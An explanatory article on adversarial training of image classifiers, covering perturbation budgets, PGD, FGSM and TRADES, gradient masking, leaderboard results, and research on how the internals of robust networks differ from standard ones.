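# How adversarial training makes neural networks robust, and whether the mechanism can be read from the trained network

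## What is adversarial training, and how is robustness measured?

Adversarial training means training a neural network on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to make that same network fail. It is the most widely studied defence against adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs with a change too small to matter to a person but that causes a network to get them wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list, and the definitions below are written for them.

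### Layers, losses and gradients

A classifier of this kind is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layers before it, forms weighted sums of them, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, often one that just replaces negative values with zero. The results are called the layer's activations. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

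The loss measures how badly the network's answer fits the true label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation can also give the gradient with respect to the input, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. Ordinary training doesn't use this second gradient, but an attacker can use it to choose pixel changes that raise the loss.

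A layer with 500 activations represents each image as a point in a 500-dimensional space. Researchers often model a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction in that space. The direction doesn't have to match any single unit of the layer. The dot product of an image's activations with a vector of length one in that direction measures how strongly the image has the feature. Nobody has shown that this model fits every feature of every network, but it makes the effect of an attack easy to describe. If altering the image shifts its activations by some vector, the measured strength of the feature changes by the dot product of that shift with the feature's length-one vector.

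### The perturbation budget

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) got GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, to change its label for a photograph by moving each pixel value by only 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record. Random noise has to be very strong to fool most networks. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain in their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that this is because the decision boundary (the surface where the answer switches from one class to another) lies far from a typical image in most directions. It lies very close in a few directions, and an attack searches for those.

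Researchers define "a small change" with a perturbation budget, which consists of a norm that measures the change and a number ε that limits its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel at once, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over the whole picture.

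CIFAR-10 is a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and its standard ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. Each colour value in an image is a whole number from 0 to 255, and the budget allows each one to change by up to eight in either direction, about 3% of the range. If all 3,072 values in an image change by eight, the total change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows a weaker attack.

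A threat model specifies both the attacker's budget and what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, which most of this research assumes, the attacker has the architecture and all the weights, and can therefore compute gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the network's outputs, or has to build the attack on a different network, in which case it may not work on the target.

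### A worked example

For example, suppose a linear classifier has two inputs with weights (1, −2) and assigns class A to positive scores and class B to negative ones. The inputs (0.5, 0.15) score 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the classifier labels them A. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can change each input by up to 0.1. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker reduces the first input to 0.4 and raises the second to 0.25. The score becomes 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which changes the label to B. The score falls by 0.3, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (1 + 2). Goodfellow and colleagues derived this rule for linear models in general.

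Defending against this attack requires changing the ratio between the weights. Halving both gives scores of 0.1 before the attack and −0.05 after it, so the attack still changes the answer. With weights (1, 0), the input scores 0.5, and the attacker can lower that only to 0.4. The simplest defence here is to set the second weight to zero, since two thirds of the damage came through it. But the second input may have carried real information. The point (0.3, 0.4) scores −0.5 with the old weights and 0.3 with the new ones, so if B was the right answer, the defended classifier now gets an unaltered input wrong.

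The problem is much worse with thousands of inputs than with two. With 3,072 inputs and a budget of 8/255, the worst-case shift in the score is about 96 times the average absolute weight. If each input instead moves eight levels up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel out. When all the weights have the same magnitude, the typical shift is less than twice that magnitude. Goodfellow and colleagues measured the effect of worst-case changes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A linear classifier told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, but its error rose to 99% when they moved every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction.

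### The min-max objective and PGD

Standard training picks the weights θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y) over images x with labels y. Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the average:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the perturbation δ within the budget that hurts this network most on this image. The outer minimum is the defender's, to find weights for which even that worst case has a low loss. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, took the form from robust optimisation, a field that looks for solutions which stay good when the data are slightly wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into the recipe that most later work builds on. They approximate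 the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which for one image and an ℓ∞ budget runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point inside the box of allowed changes around the image.
2. Run the network on that point and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
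4. Pull any value that has left the box back to the edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then update the network's weights on the altered image with its original label.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of two pixel levels each, within a total budget of eight levels. The attack starts from scratch each time an image is reused, because the weights have changed and the old perturbation may no longer work. This takes a lot of computation, since every PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network.

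PGD may not find the worst-case input, because the loss, as a function of the input, has many separate peaks and PGD might climb a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the peaks lay far apart but had nearly the same height, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. The outer step, which updates the weights, isn't guaranteed to work either. By Danskin's theorem, an update computed at the worst-case input reduces the worst-case loss, but the theorem requires a smooth function and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds here. The adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments, except in some small networks that learned the ordinary task well but gave every image the same label under PGD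 training.

### Two variants: FGSM and TRADES

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step predecessor of PGD. It moves every input value by the full budget in the direction of the loss gradient's sign. This gives the exact worst case for a linear classifier. For a deep network it only estimates the worst case from the local slope, but it takes little compute, which made adversarial training practical. Their MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after standard training and 17.9% after training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images. After training with random noise of the same size, the error rate was still between 86% and 90%.

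Training on one-step FGSM examples can fail completely against a stronger attacker. Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets a network overfits to the narrow set of examples FGSM produces and has no resistance to PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples classified 74.7% of attacked images correctly with a budget of 2/255. With a budget of 8/255 it classified none of them correctly, though it still got 84.9% of unaltered images right.

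Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) changed the loss instead of the attack. Their method, TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starts from an identity. The error under attack is the sum of the ordinary error and a boundary error, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The TRADES loss has one term for each:

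L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ within ε of x

Here f(x) is the network's output on the image. The first term penalises wrong labels on the clean image. The second term doesn't use the label, and penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean image and on its worst neighbour. This penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The weight β (written 1/λ in the original) sets how much ordinary accuracy the trainer is willing to give up for robustness. With a large β, Zhang and colleagues' network classified 56.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network with the same architecture and under the same 20-step PGD attack.

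### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the price between them

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues' first CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training.

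That loss of clean accuracy is typical, but its size depends on the data. Raising the TRADES penalty from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST the same change lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point, probably because the task is easier, as Zhang and colleagues remark. Goodfellow and colleagues even found that FGSM training slightly reduced clean error on MNIST.

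It is harder to settle whether some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which it is. The input is a single number, and the correct label alternates between two classes in stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no mistakes on clean inputs but fails on every attacked one, because the attacker can always move the input across a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time in both conditions. However, the attacker in this example moves inputs into regions where the true label is different. With photographs at the usual perturbation sizes, a person would mostly see no change of class, so the example proves that a trade-off can exist but explains little about why real networks show one.

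### Why weak attacks mislead

Robust accuracy is measured as the share of images on which a particular attack fails. No attack can try every perturbation in the budget, so the measured value is an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it. As a result, many defences in the late 2010s appeared robust when they were not. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine ICLR 2018 defences that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. They found that seven relied on gradient masking, which leaves adversarial examples in place but stops the gradients from leading to them.

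Some of the seven defences put a non-differentiable filter in front of the network, which blocked any usable gradient. Others randomised the input or the network, or ran the input through such a long loop of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues found ways to counter each method. When a filter left images nearly unchanged, they ran it normally in the forward pass but computed the gradient as if the filter did nothing. When a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many draws. They broke six of the defences completely and one in part. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking gradients, and their attacks did not reduce its claimed robustness of 47% on CIFAR-10.

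They also listed symptoms of masking: a one-step attack beats an iterated one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random search finds adversarial examples where gradients find none, or an attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails, even though the attacker could simply replace the picture. The collapse of FGSM training fits the first symptom, because the network has learned to defeat only the single-step attack.

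The problem persists. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a defence that combines a network's intermediate layers over several noisy copies of the image. When they adapted the attack to the defence, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 62% to 11%.

Most papers now report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, the third searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth uses no gradients, so masked gradients are unlikely to inflate the score (*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 2025). The choice of attack matters even for defences that don't rely on masked gradients. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation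 Ratio* had 51.3% robust accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. In the tests of *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all standard networks to below 10%.

### Where the figures stand

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust image classifiers by AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks that outsiders tailor to a particular defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 entries with networks that had standard training. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10, with a thousand classes, and its usual budget is half that of CIFAR-10. The leaders in each category were as follows.

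| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy of the leader | Its clean accuracy | Best clean accuracy of any standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

These are the leaderboard's best figures, but its newest entry dates from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere. The comparison in the last column also slightly favors the standard networks, because many of them have stronger architectures. When Bunzel matched architectures, the average loss in clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet under the ℓ∞ budgets, though for about half of all the entries the match was only a related architecture. All four leaders combine adversarial training with a step from *MeanSparse* (2024),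 which is applied to the trained network and blocks part of the variation in its activations that attackers can still exploit. The same step adds no robustness to a network with standard training, so its benefit depends on adversarial training.

Developers of language models and agents built on them use a looser form of adversarial training. Human testers and automated attackers search for prompts, or instructions hidden in web pages and files, that make the current model misbehave, and the developers then train the model to refuse or ignore them. Text has no natural equivalent of a limit of eight levels per pixel, so robustness is harder to define and measure for text than for images.

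Even for images, where the definitions are exact, they cover only a network's behaviour. The min-max objective specifies which input changes the network's answer must withstand, but not how the network should withstand them. In the two-weight classifier, the mechanism was visible because one weight had become zero. A network with millions of weights could also stop using information that a small perturbation can reverse, or it could keep using that information but compute it in a way that is harder to disrupt. Its robust accuracy might be the same in either case. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, call the training dynamics a black box and the internal mechanisms an open research problem.

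## What is measurably different inside a robust network?

Researchers have compared standard and robust networks by recording the activations of the hidden layers (those between the input and the output) as images pass through, and by working out which properties of an image the output depends on. They have found large differences with both methods. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2022 and used convolutional networks, which were then the usual kind of image classifier. Researchers have tested only some of the findings on newer architectures.

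### Units that rarely switch off

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. Each kernel produces a feature map, which is a grid of activations with one value per position. Most convolutional networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) compared the feature maps of standard and robust networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They counted the maps in which at least 95% of the values exceeded a threshold on every image in the dataset. Robust networks had more of these always-active maps in every architecture they tried, and the number mostly grew with the perturbation budget used in training.

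A ReLU does nothing to a value that is already positive. If a unit computes ReLU(s + 3), and s stays between −2 and 2 for every image, the output is always s + 3, a plain weighted sum. A network made only of such units would be a linear classifier, however many layers it had. Robust networks are far from that extreme, but their intermediate layers make less use of the non-linearity, so the functions they can express are less complicated. Carletti and colleagues also suggest that the always-active maps act as gates that regulate the other maps, but they did not test this.

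They next looked for feature maps that duplicate each other. For each image, they compared every pair of active maps by cosine similarity, the dot product of the two maps divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when one map is a scaled copy of the other. They grouped maps with a similarity above 0.95 and counted a map as redundant if its group contained another map. Redundancy rose with robustness, most clearly in large networks. The average similarity over all pairs, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also rose.

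Some of this redundancy may come from the constant activity. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract a map's average value, so two maps that are positive everywhere and nearly flat will look alike even if their small variations are unrelated. If the flat part of each such map is six times as large as the variation, their similarity is 36/37, or 0.97, which is above the threshold. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, measured a ratio of this kind in the first layer of a small CIFAR-10 network. The constant part of the activations was 2.03 times as large as the rest after standard training and 6.36 times as large after adversarial training. Because they studied a different network, we would need to repeat the count with the averages subtracted to learn how many of the duplicates are merely flat.

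Carletti and colleagues conclude that robust networks have less effective capacity than their size suggests. That would fit Mądry and colleagues' observation that some small networks fail under PGD training. Carletti and colleagues also compare the networks' redundancy to error-correcting codes, which protect a message by repeating parts of it. This comparison seems weaker. Averaging copies of a signal removes noise that differs between copies, but an attack shifts all the copies together if they come from the same pixels by nearly the same computation.

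All of these networks were convolutional. Carletti and colleagues left to later work vision transformers, a newer architecture that many leading classifiers use. The count of always-active maps would have to be adapted for them, because modern transformers mostly replace the ReLU with smooth functions that have no sharp cut-off at zero.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of these networks is a linear classifier applied to the final activations. Carletti and colleagues froze every earlier layer of robust networks, then reset the last layer's weights and retrained it on clean images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent. In each row, the attack budget equals the training budget.

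| Training budget (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, retrained | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.3 | 88.8 | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| 1 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 51.4 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 72.2 | 33.4 | 20.4 |
| 3 | 59.3 | 67.7 | 22.9 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 46.5 | 56.5 | 16.3 | 4.9 |

The frozen layers evidently still carried information that helps on ordinary images, but the original last layer mostly didn't use it. An attacker can corrupt that information, so using it lowers robust accuracy. Part of a network's robustness therefore depends on which combinations of activations the last layer uses. Carletti and colleagues speculate that the unused information is left over from early training, when the attacks were too weak to discourage it.

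The effect is small at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, and becomes large only at budgets several times higher. It is also smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer convolutional network) trained with a budget of 3 gained 1.2 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.4 points of robust accuracy. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, retrained the last layers of ImageNet networks from the same public collection with a different recipe. Their networks also lost some robustness, but clean accuracy fell instead of rising, so the loss of robustness is the more reliable result.

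### Which layers change most

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided several networks into six blocks of layers, then reset and retrained some blocks while keeping the rest frozen. On CIFAR-10, a standard network became robust when they retrained its early blocks adversarially, but not when they retrained only the late ones. Conversely, retraining just the first two blocks of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy. In a layer-by-layer test of an 18-layer network, the first layer brought the largest gain in robustness, and the gains levelled off after the seventh.

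On ImageNet the middle blocks also mattered. Siddiqui and Breuel attribute this partly to the larger images, in which an object covers more pixels and a layer has to combine information from a wider area to detect it. Their ImageNet result comes from a single ResNet-50 trained with a one-step attack, so the exact position of the important layers is uncertain.

They also plotted the activations of clean and attacked images in two dimensions. In a standard network, the two groups already differed after the first block and barely overlapped after the fourth. An attack that makes the network label a cat as a dog therefore produces activations that ordinary images of either animal rarely produce, rather than simply those of a dog. In a robust network, the early layers bring the activations of clean and attacked images back together.

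Robust early layers seem to be necessary, but the table above suggests they aren't sufficient, at least at large budgets. Some networks lost more than half of their robust accuracy when only the last layer was changed. Single units also differ between robust and standard networks at every depth. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020), kernels in the second layer of a robust network were harder to disturb than those of a standard network, and the gap was wider in higher layers.

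The change in the first layer is visible in the weights. Huang and colleagues found that their robust network's first-layer kernels were smoother than the standard network's and more alike across the three colour channels. A smooth kernel mostly averages neighbouring pixels, while a jagged one subtracts them from each other, so the robust network's first layer passes on broad patches of brightness and suppresses fine detail.

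### How far an attack moves the activations

To compare whole layers, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA). It starts with two tables of activations, R and R′, for the same set of images. Each row belongs to an image and each column to a unit, and the average of every column has been subtracted. Linear CKA is then

CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R′ᵀR′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect, CKA asks whether the two layers agree about which images are similar to which. It runs from 0 to 1, and it ignores the order of the units and any rotation or rescaling of the whole space.

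The two tables can come from the same layer, one from clean images and one from attacked images. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that these tables were clearly different in standard networks and very similar in robust ones, both for networks trained with labels and for networks that learned by comparing altered copies of unlabelled images.

CKA can also compare different layers of one network. Huang and colleagues found that shallow and deep layers resembled each other less in the robust network than in the standard one. They compared the layers only on attacked images, which may have affected the result. But *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) also found that adversarial training made the layers of an ImageNet ResNet-50 differ more from each other. It used a variant of CKA that picks up small-scale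 structure.

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) describes 48 small networks trained on MNIST digits, either with no defence or on one of three single-step attacks. The study measured how far an attack moved an image's activations, relative to the typical distance between two clean images. The networks trained on what the paper calls the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy under that same attack. Yet their activations moved furthest on average across all three attacks, by 0.233 at the largest budget. The two results are not directly comparable because they cover different sets of attacks, though they seem at first to break the link between stable activations and robust accuracy.

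The likely reason is that the attacks differed in strength. Their ℓ∞ attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, so usually only one pixel moves by the full budget, while FGSM moves every pixel that far. At one shared budget, undefended networks lost 23 points of accuracy under FGSM and less than 6 under the other attack. When all the networks faced FGSM at the largest budget, the conflict disappeared:

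| Training | Accuracy lost under FGSM (points) | Relative movement of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 | 0.206 |

No attack moved the activations of a robust network further than those of a standard one in any of the 45 comparisons. Activation movement and accuracy are still not interchangeable measures, because training on the ℓ∞ attack reduced the movement by over a quarter but saved relatively little accuracy.

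### Do robust networks resemble one another?

If robust networks all converged on the same internal representations, a finding about one would apply to the rest. Jones, Springer and colleagues argued that something like this happens in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022). They first had to deal with a flaw in the usual similarity scores, such as CKA (explained in Jones, *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, 2022). Eyes and ears, for example, tend to occur in the same pictures, so a network that detects only eyes and one that detects only ears will group the same photographs together. CKA therefore rates the two networks as similar, although they use different information.

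Their solution was image inversion, which adjusts the pixels of an unrelated photograph until a network's activations match those for a target photograph. Ideally, this adds only the features that the network uses. Inverting the eye detector should produce an image with eyes and no ears, to which the ear detector would respond quite differently. On such images, networks with different architectures were less similar than earlier studies had suggested, but more robust networks were more similar to each other.

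Klabunde and colleagues repeated the test with CKA and three other measures, and on more datasets. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, robust networks resembled one another more than standard networks did by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one measure showed a significant trend, and it compares only the nearest neighbours of each image. On inverted images, the trend held for every dataset.

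The networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less as robustness increased. Robust networks make more mistakes, which leaves more room for disagreement, but the drop in agreement was much larger than differences in accuracy could explain. Much of the extra disagreement came from the last layer. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the last layers of the robust ImageNet networks with newly trained linear classifiers, the new classifiers agreed with one another more than the original layers had, even though they were less accurate.

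A related measure, shared invariance, supports part of the claim. Two networks share an invariance if a change to the input that leaves one network's activations unaltered also leaves the other's unaltered. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022), adversarial training increased shared invariances in all layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CKA scores were high for almost every pair of networks and didn't show this increase. However, networks trained by different methods shared fewer invariances than networks trained by the same method. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title of Jones and colleagues' paper: robust networks extract more of the same information from an image, but they still differ.

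### Gradients and visualisations that look like objects

The best-known difference is in the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one value for every pixel and colour channel, so researchers can display it as a picture. For a standard network, the picture looks like noise. In 2018, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues reported that for a robust network it traces the object in the photograph. Later authors call such gradients perceptually aligned.

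The effect also appears in transformers. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared standard and robust Swin transformers on ImageNet. The robust models' gradients resembled the input images, concentrated on their edges, and were much smaller. The absolute values of the gradient summed to 3,892 on average for a standard Swin transformer and to 37 for a robust one of the same design. For ResNet-50, the averages were 3,013 and 57. Published pictures of gradients usually don't show this difference in size, because researchers rescale each gradient before displaying it.

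Following the gradient for many steps produces a feature visualisation, an image that strongly activates one chosen unit. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) started from noise or a random photograph and used PGD to maximise individual activations just before the last layer. This tends to give patterns that people can't interpret when the network is standard, but the results from robust networks were much easier to describe in words. Engstrom and colleagues could also add a unit's feature to an unrelated photograph by maximising that unit's activation.

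Inversions show the same contrast. Klabunde and colleagues altered a starting photograph to make its activations match those of a target image. With standard ImageNet networks, the activations nearly matched, but the final image still looked almost exactly like the starting photograph. With robust networks, parts of the target became visible. When the target was a picture of a fish, the fins and body texture appeared but the dark background did not, which suggests that these networks relied mainly on the fish.

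This legibility reduces privacy. A model inversion attack uses a network's gradients to reconstruct images typical of its training data, such as the face of a person it has learned to recognise. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), more robust networks generally had more recognisable structure in the gradients these attacks use, and robustness predicted how much a network leaked about its training data.

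### Shape, coarse patterns and colour

Other experiments remove or distort part of an image and measure how the network's accuracy changes. Geirhos and colleagues had shown by 2019 that standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture. That year, Zhang and Zhu tested adversarially trained networks on images that preserved either shape or texture and found that these networks depended more on shapes and edges, as Carletti and colleagues recount.

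Fourier analysis describes such differences more precisely. An image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly and give the broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves give the fine detail. Standard networks can use frequencies that people barely notice. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested a network on ImageNet pictures with only the high frequencies left. The remaining detail was nearly invisible to people, but the network classified more than half of the pictures correctly.

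Yin and colleagues then added waves of fixed ℓ2 norm to CIFAR-10 images, one at a time, and recorded the error rate at each frequency. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The robust network made far fewer errors at high frequencies but somewhat more at the very lowest. When they instead added random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half the robust network's.

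This weakness affects accuracy on ordinary image damage such as fog and reduced contrast, which mostly change low frequencies. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier result in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. Training with Gaussian noise shifted their networks toward low frequencies in much the same way, so the shift isn't unique to adversarial training. Frequency is only a partial explanation, because when they trained a network on noise with the same frequency content as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

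Huang and colleagues removed all but the lowest quarter of the frequency components from the input of a robust CIFAR-10 network. Clean accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 74.2%, and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 43.1% to 46.1%. The network evidently relied little on fine detail, and some of the detail it did use helped the attacker.

Yin and colleagues chose the frequencies to test in advance, whereas Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, used an optimiser to find the ones that matter to a trained network. They froze the network and placed a mask in front of it that multiplies each frequency of the image by an adjustable number. The optimiser shrank these numbers as far as it could while keeping the network's loss unchanged, leaving only the frequencies the network needed. The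 mask for an adversarially trained network gave more weight to low frequencies than the mask for a standard one, but the shift was stronger in some directions across the image than in others. Their evidence comes from one small architecture and greyscale pictures of five ImageNet classes.

They also fitted masks to individual images for the standard network. These masks kept very few frequencies, and the filtered pictures looked like unrecognisable textures, yet the network classified them as well as before. Removing only those frequencies instead left the pictures recognisable to people but reduced the network's accuracy by about 45%.

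The lowest-frequency component of an image is its average colour. Carletti and colleagues tested whether networks use it by replacing every pixel with that colour, which removes all shape and texture. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, a standard network classified 8.0% of these images correctly, compared with 15.6% to 17.6% for robust networks. On ImageNet, all networks scored far below 1%, but the robust ones again scored higher.

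Relying on colour makes sense under attack, because a small budget can't change the average colour much. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by only about two levels out of 255. Other changes, such as adding a coloured frame, do alter the average. When Carletti and colleagues put a frame five pixels wide around ImageNet photographs, covering less than 9% of the picture, robust networks lost more than twice as much accuracy as standard ones. The frame would hardly mislead a person, but it lies far outside the budgets the networks had trained on.

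### What legible gradients show

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation for a robust network's recognisable gradients that does not require the network to see an image as a person does. It starts from the common assumption that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A small change along the manifold turns a photograph into another plausible photograph, while a change at right angles to it, off the manifold, adds something like static.

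At any image, the gradient of a class's output splits into a part along the manifold, g_on, and a part off it, g_off. Small random noise of standard deviation σ in each pixel changes the output by an amount whose mean square is about σ²‖g‖², and the off-manifold part of the noise contributes σ²‖g_off‖² of that. The off-manifold share of the network's sensitivity is therefore

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

which is also the share of the gradient, in squared length, that points off the manifold. If g_on has length 3 and g_off has length 4, the share is 16/25, or 64%. If training shortens g_off to 1 and leaves g_on alone, it falls to 1/10, and a picture of the gradient will consist mostly of changes that occur between real images.

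For small noise, then, robustness off the manifold is equivalent to having a gradient along the manifold. The mathematics alone doesn't show that adversarial training produces this property, or that such gradients look meaningful to people.

Srinivas and colleagues argue that the training objective treats changes along the data manifold differently from changes off it, even though the attacker may make either. A classifier has to respond to some changes along the manifold, since these can turn a cat into a dog, so reducing that sensitivity raises the ordinary loss. Reducing sensitivity off the manifold does not raise the loss on real images. They admit that this argument is not a rigorous proof.

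Their experiments on CIFAR-10 mostly fit the argument. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Standard networks were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. As they strengthened the robust training, off-manifold sensitivity fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold barely changed. When they strengthened it further, both fell and clean accuracy dropped steeply.

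To judge how meaningful the gradients were, one study compared them with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates which pixel changes would make a picture more probable. The resemblance was greatest at an intermediate level of robustness and declined beyond it, so a very robust network can have gradients that are hard to read.

They also distinguish an image's full content from the part that bears on its label. A perfect classifier of cats and dogs would ignore the background, so its gradient would highlight only the animal. To test this, they added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distraction. Both networks tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network. When the background helps predict the label, as it often does with many varied classes, even a perfect classifier's gradient would include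 it.

Methods other than adversarial training also produce legible gradients. Srinivas and colleagues got them by penalising large gradients and by averaging a network's output over noisy copies of the image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports them for 1-Lipschitz networks, which are designed so that the output never changes by more than the input does. The gradients of these networks point toward the nearest real example of another class. Conversely, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made a network considerably more robust just by training its gradients to concentrate on the edges in each image. Legible gradients therefore accompany robustness regardless of how it was produced, so they can't be used to identify what adversarial training in particular has done.

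Later work also shows that the resemblance to human perception is local. A gradient describes a network's behaviour only very close to one image. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passed 90%, then estimated the number of independent directions in which the samples varied. The estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

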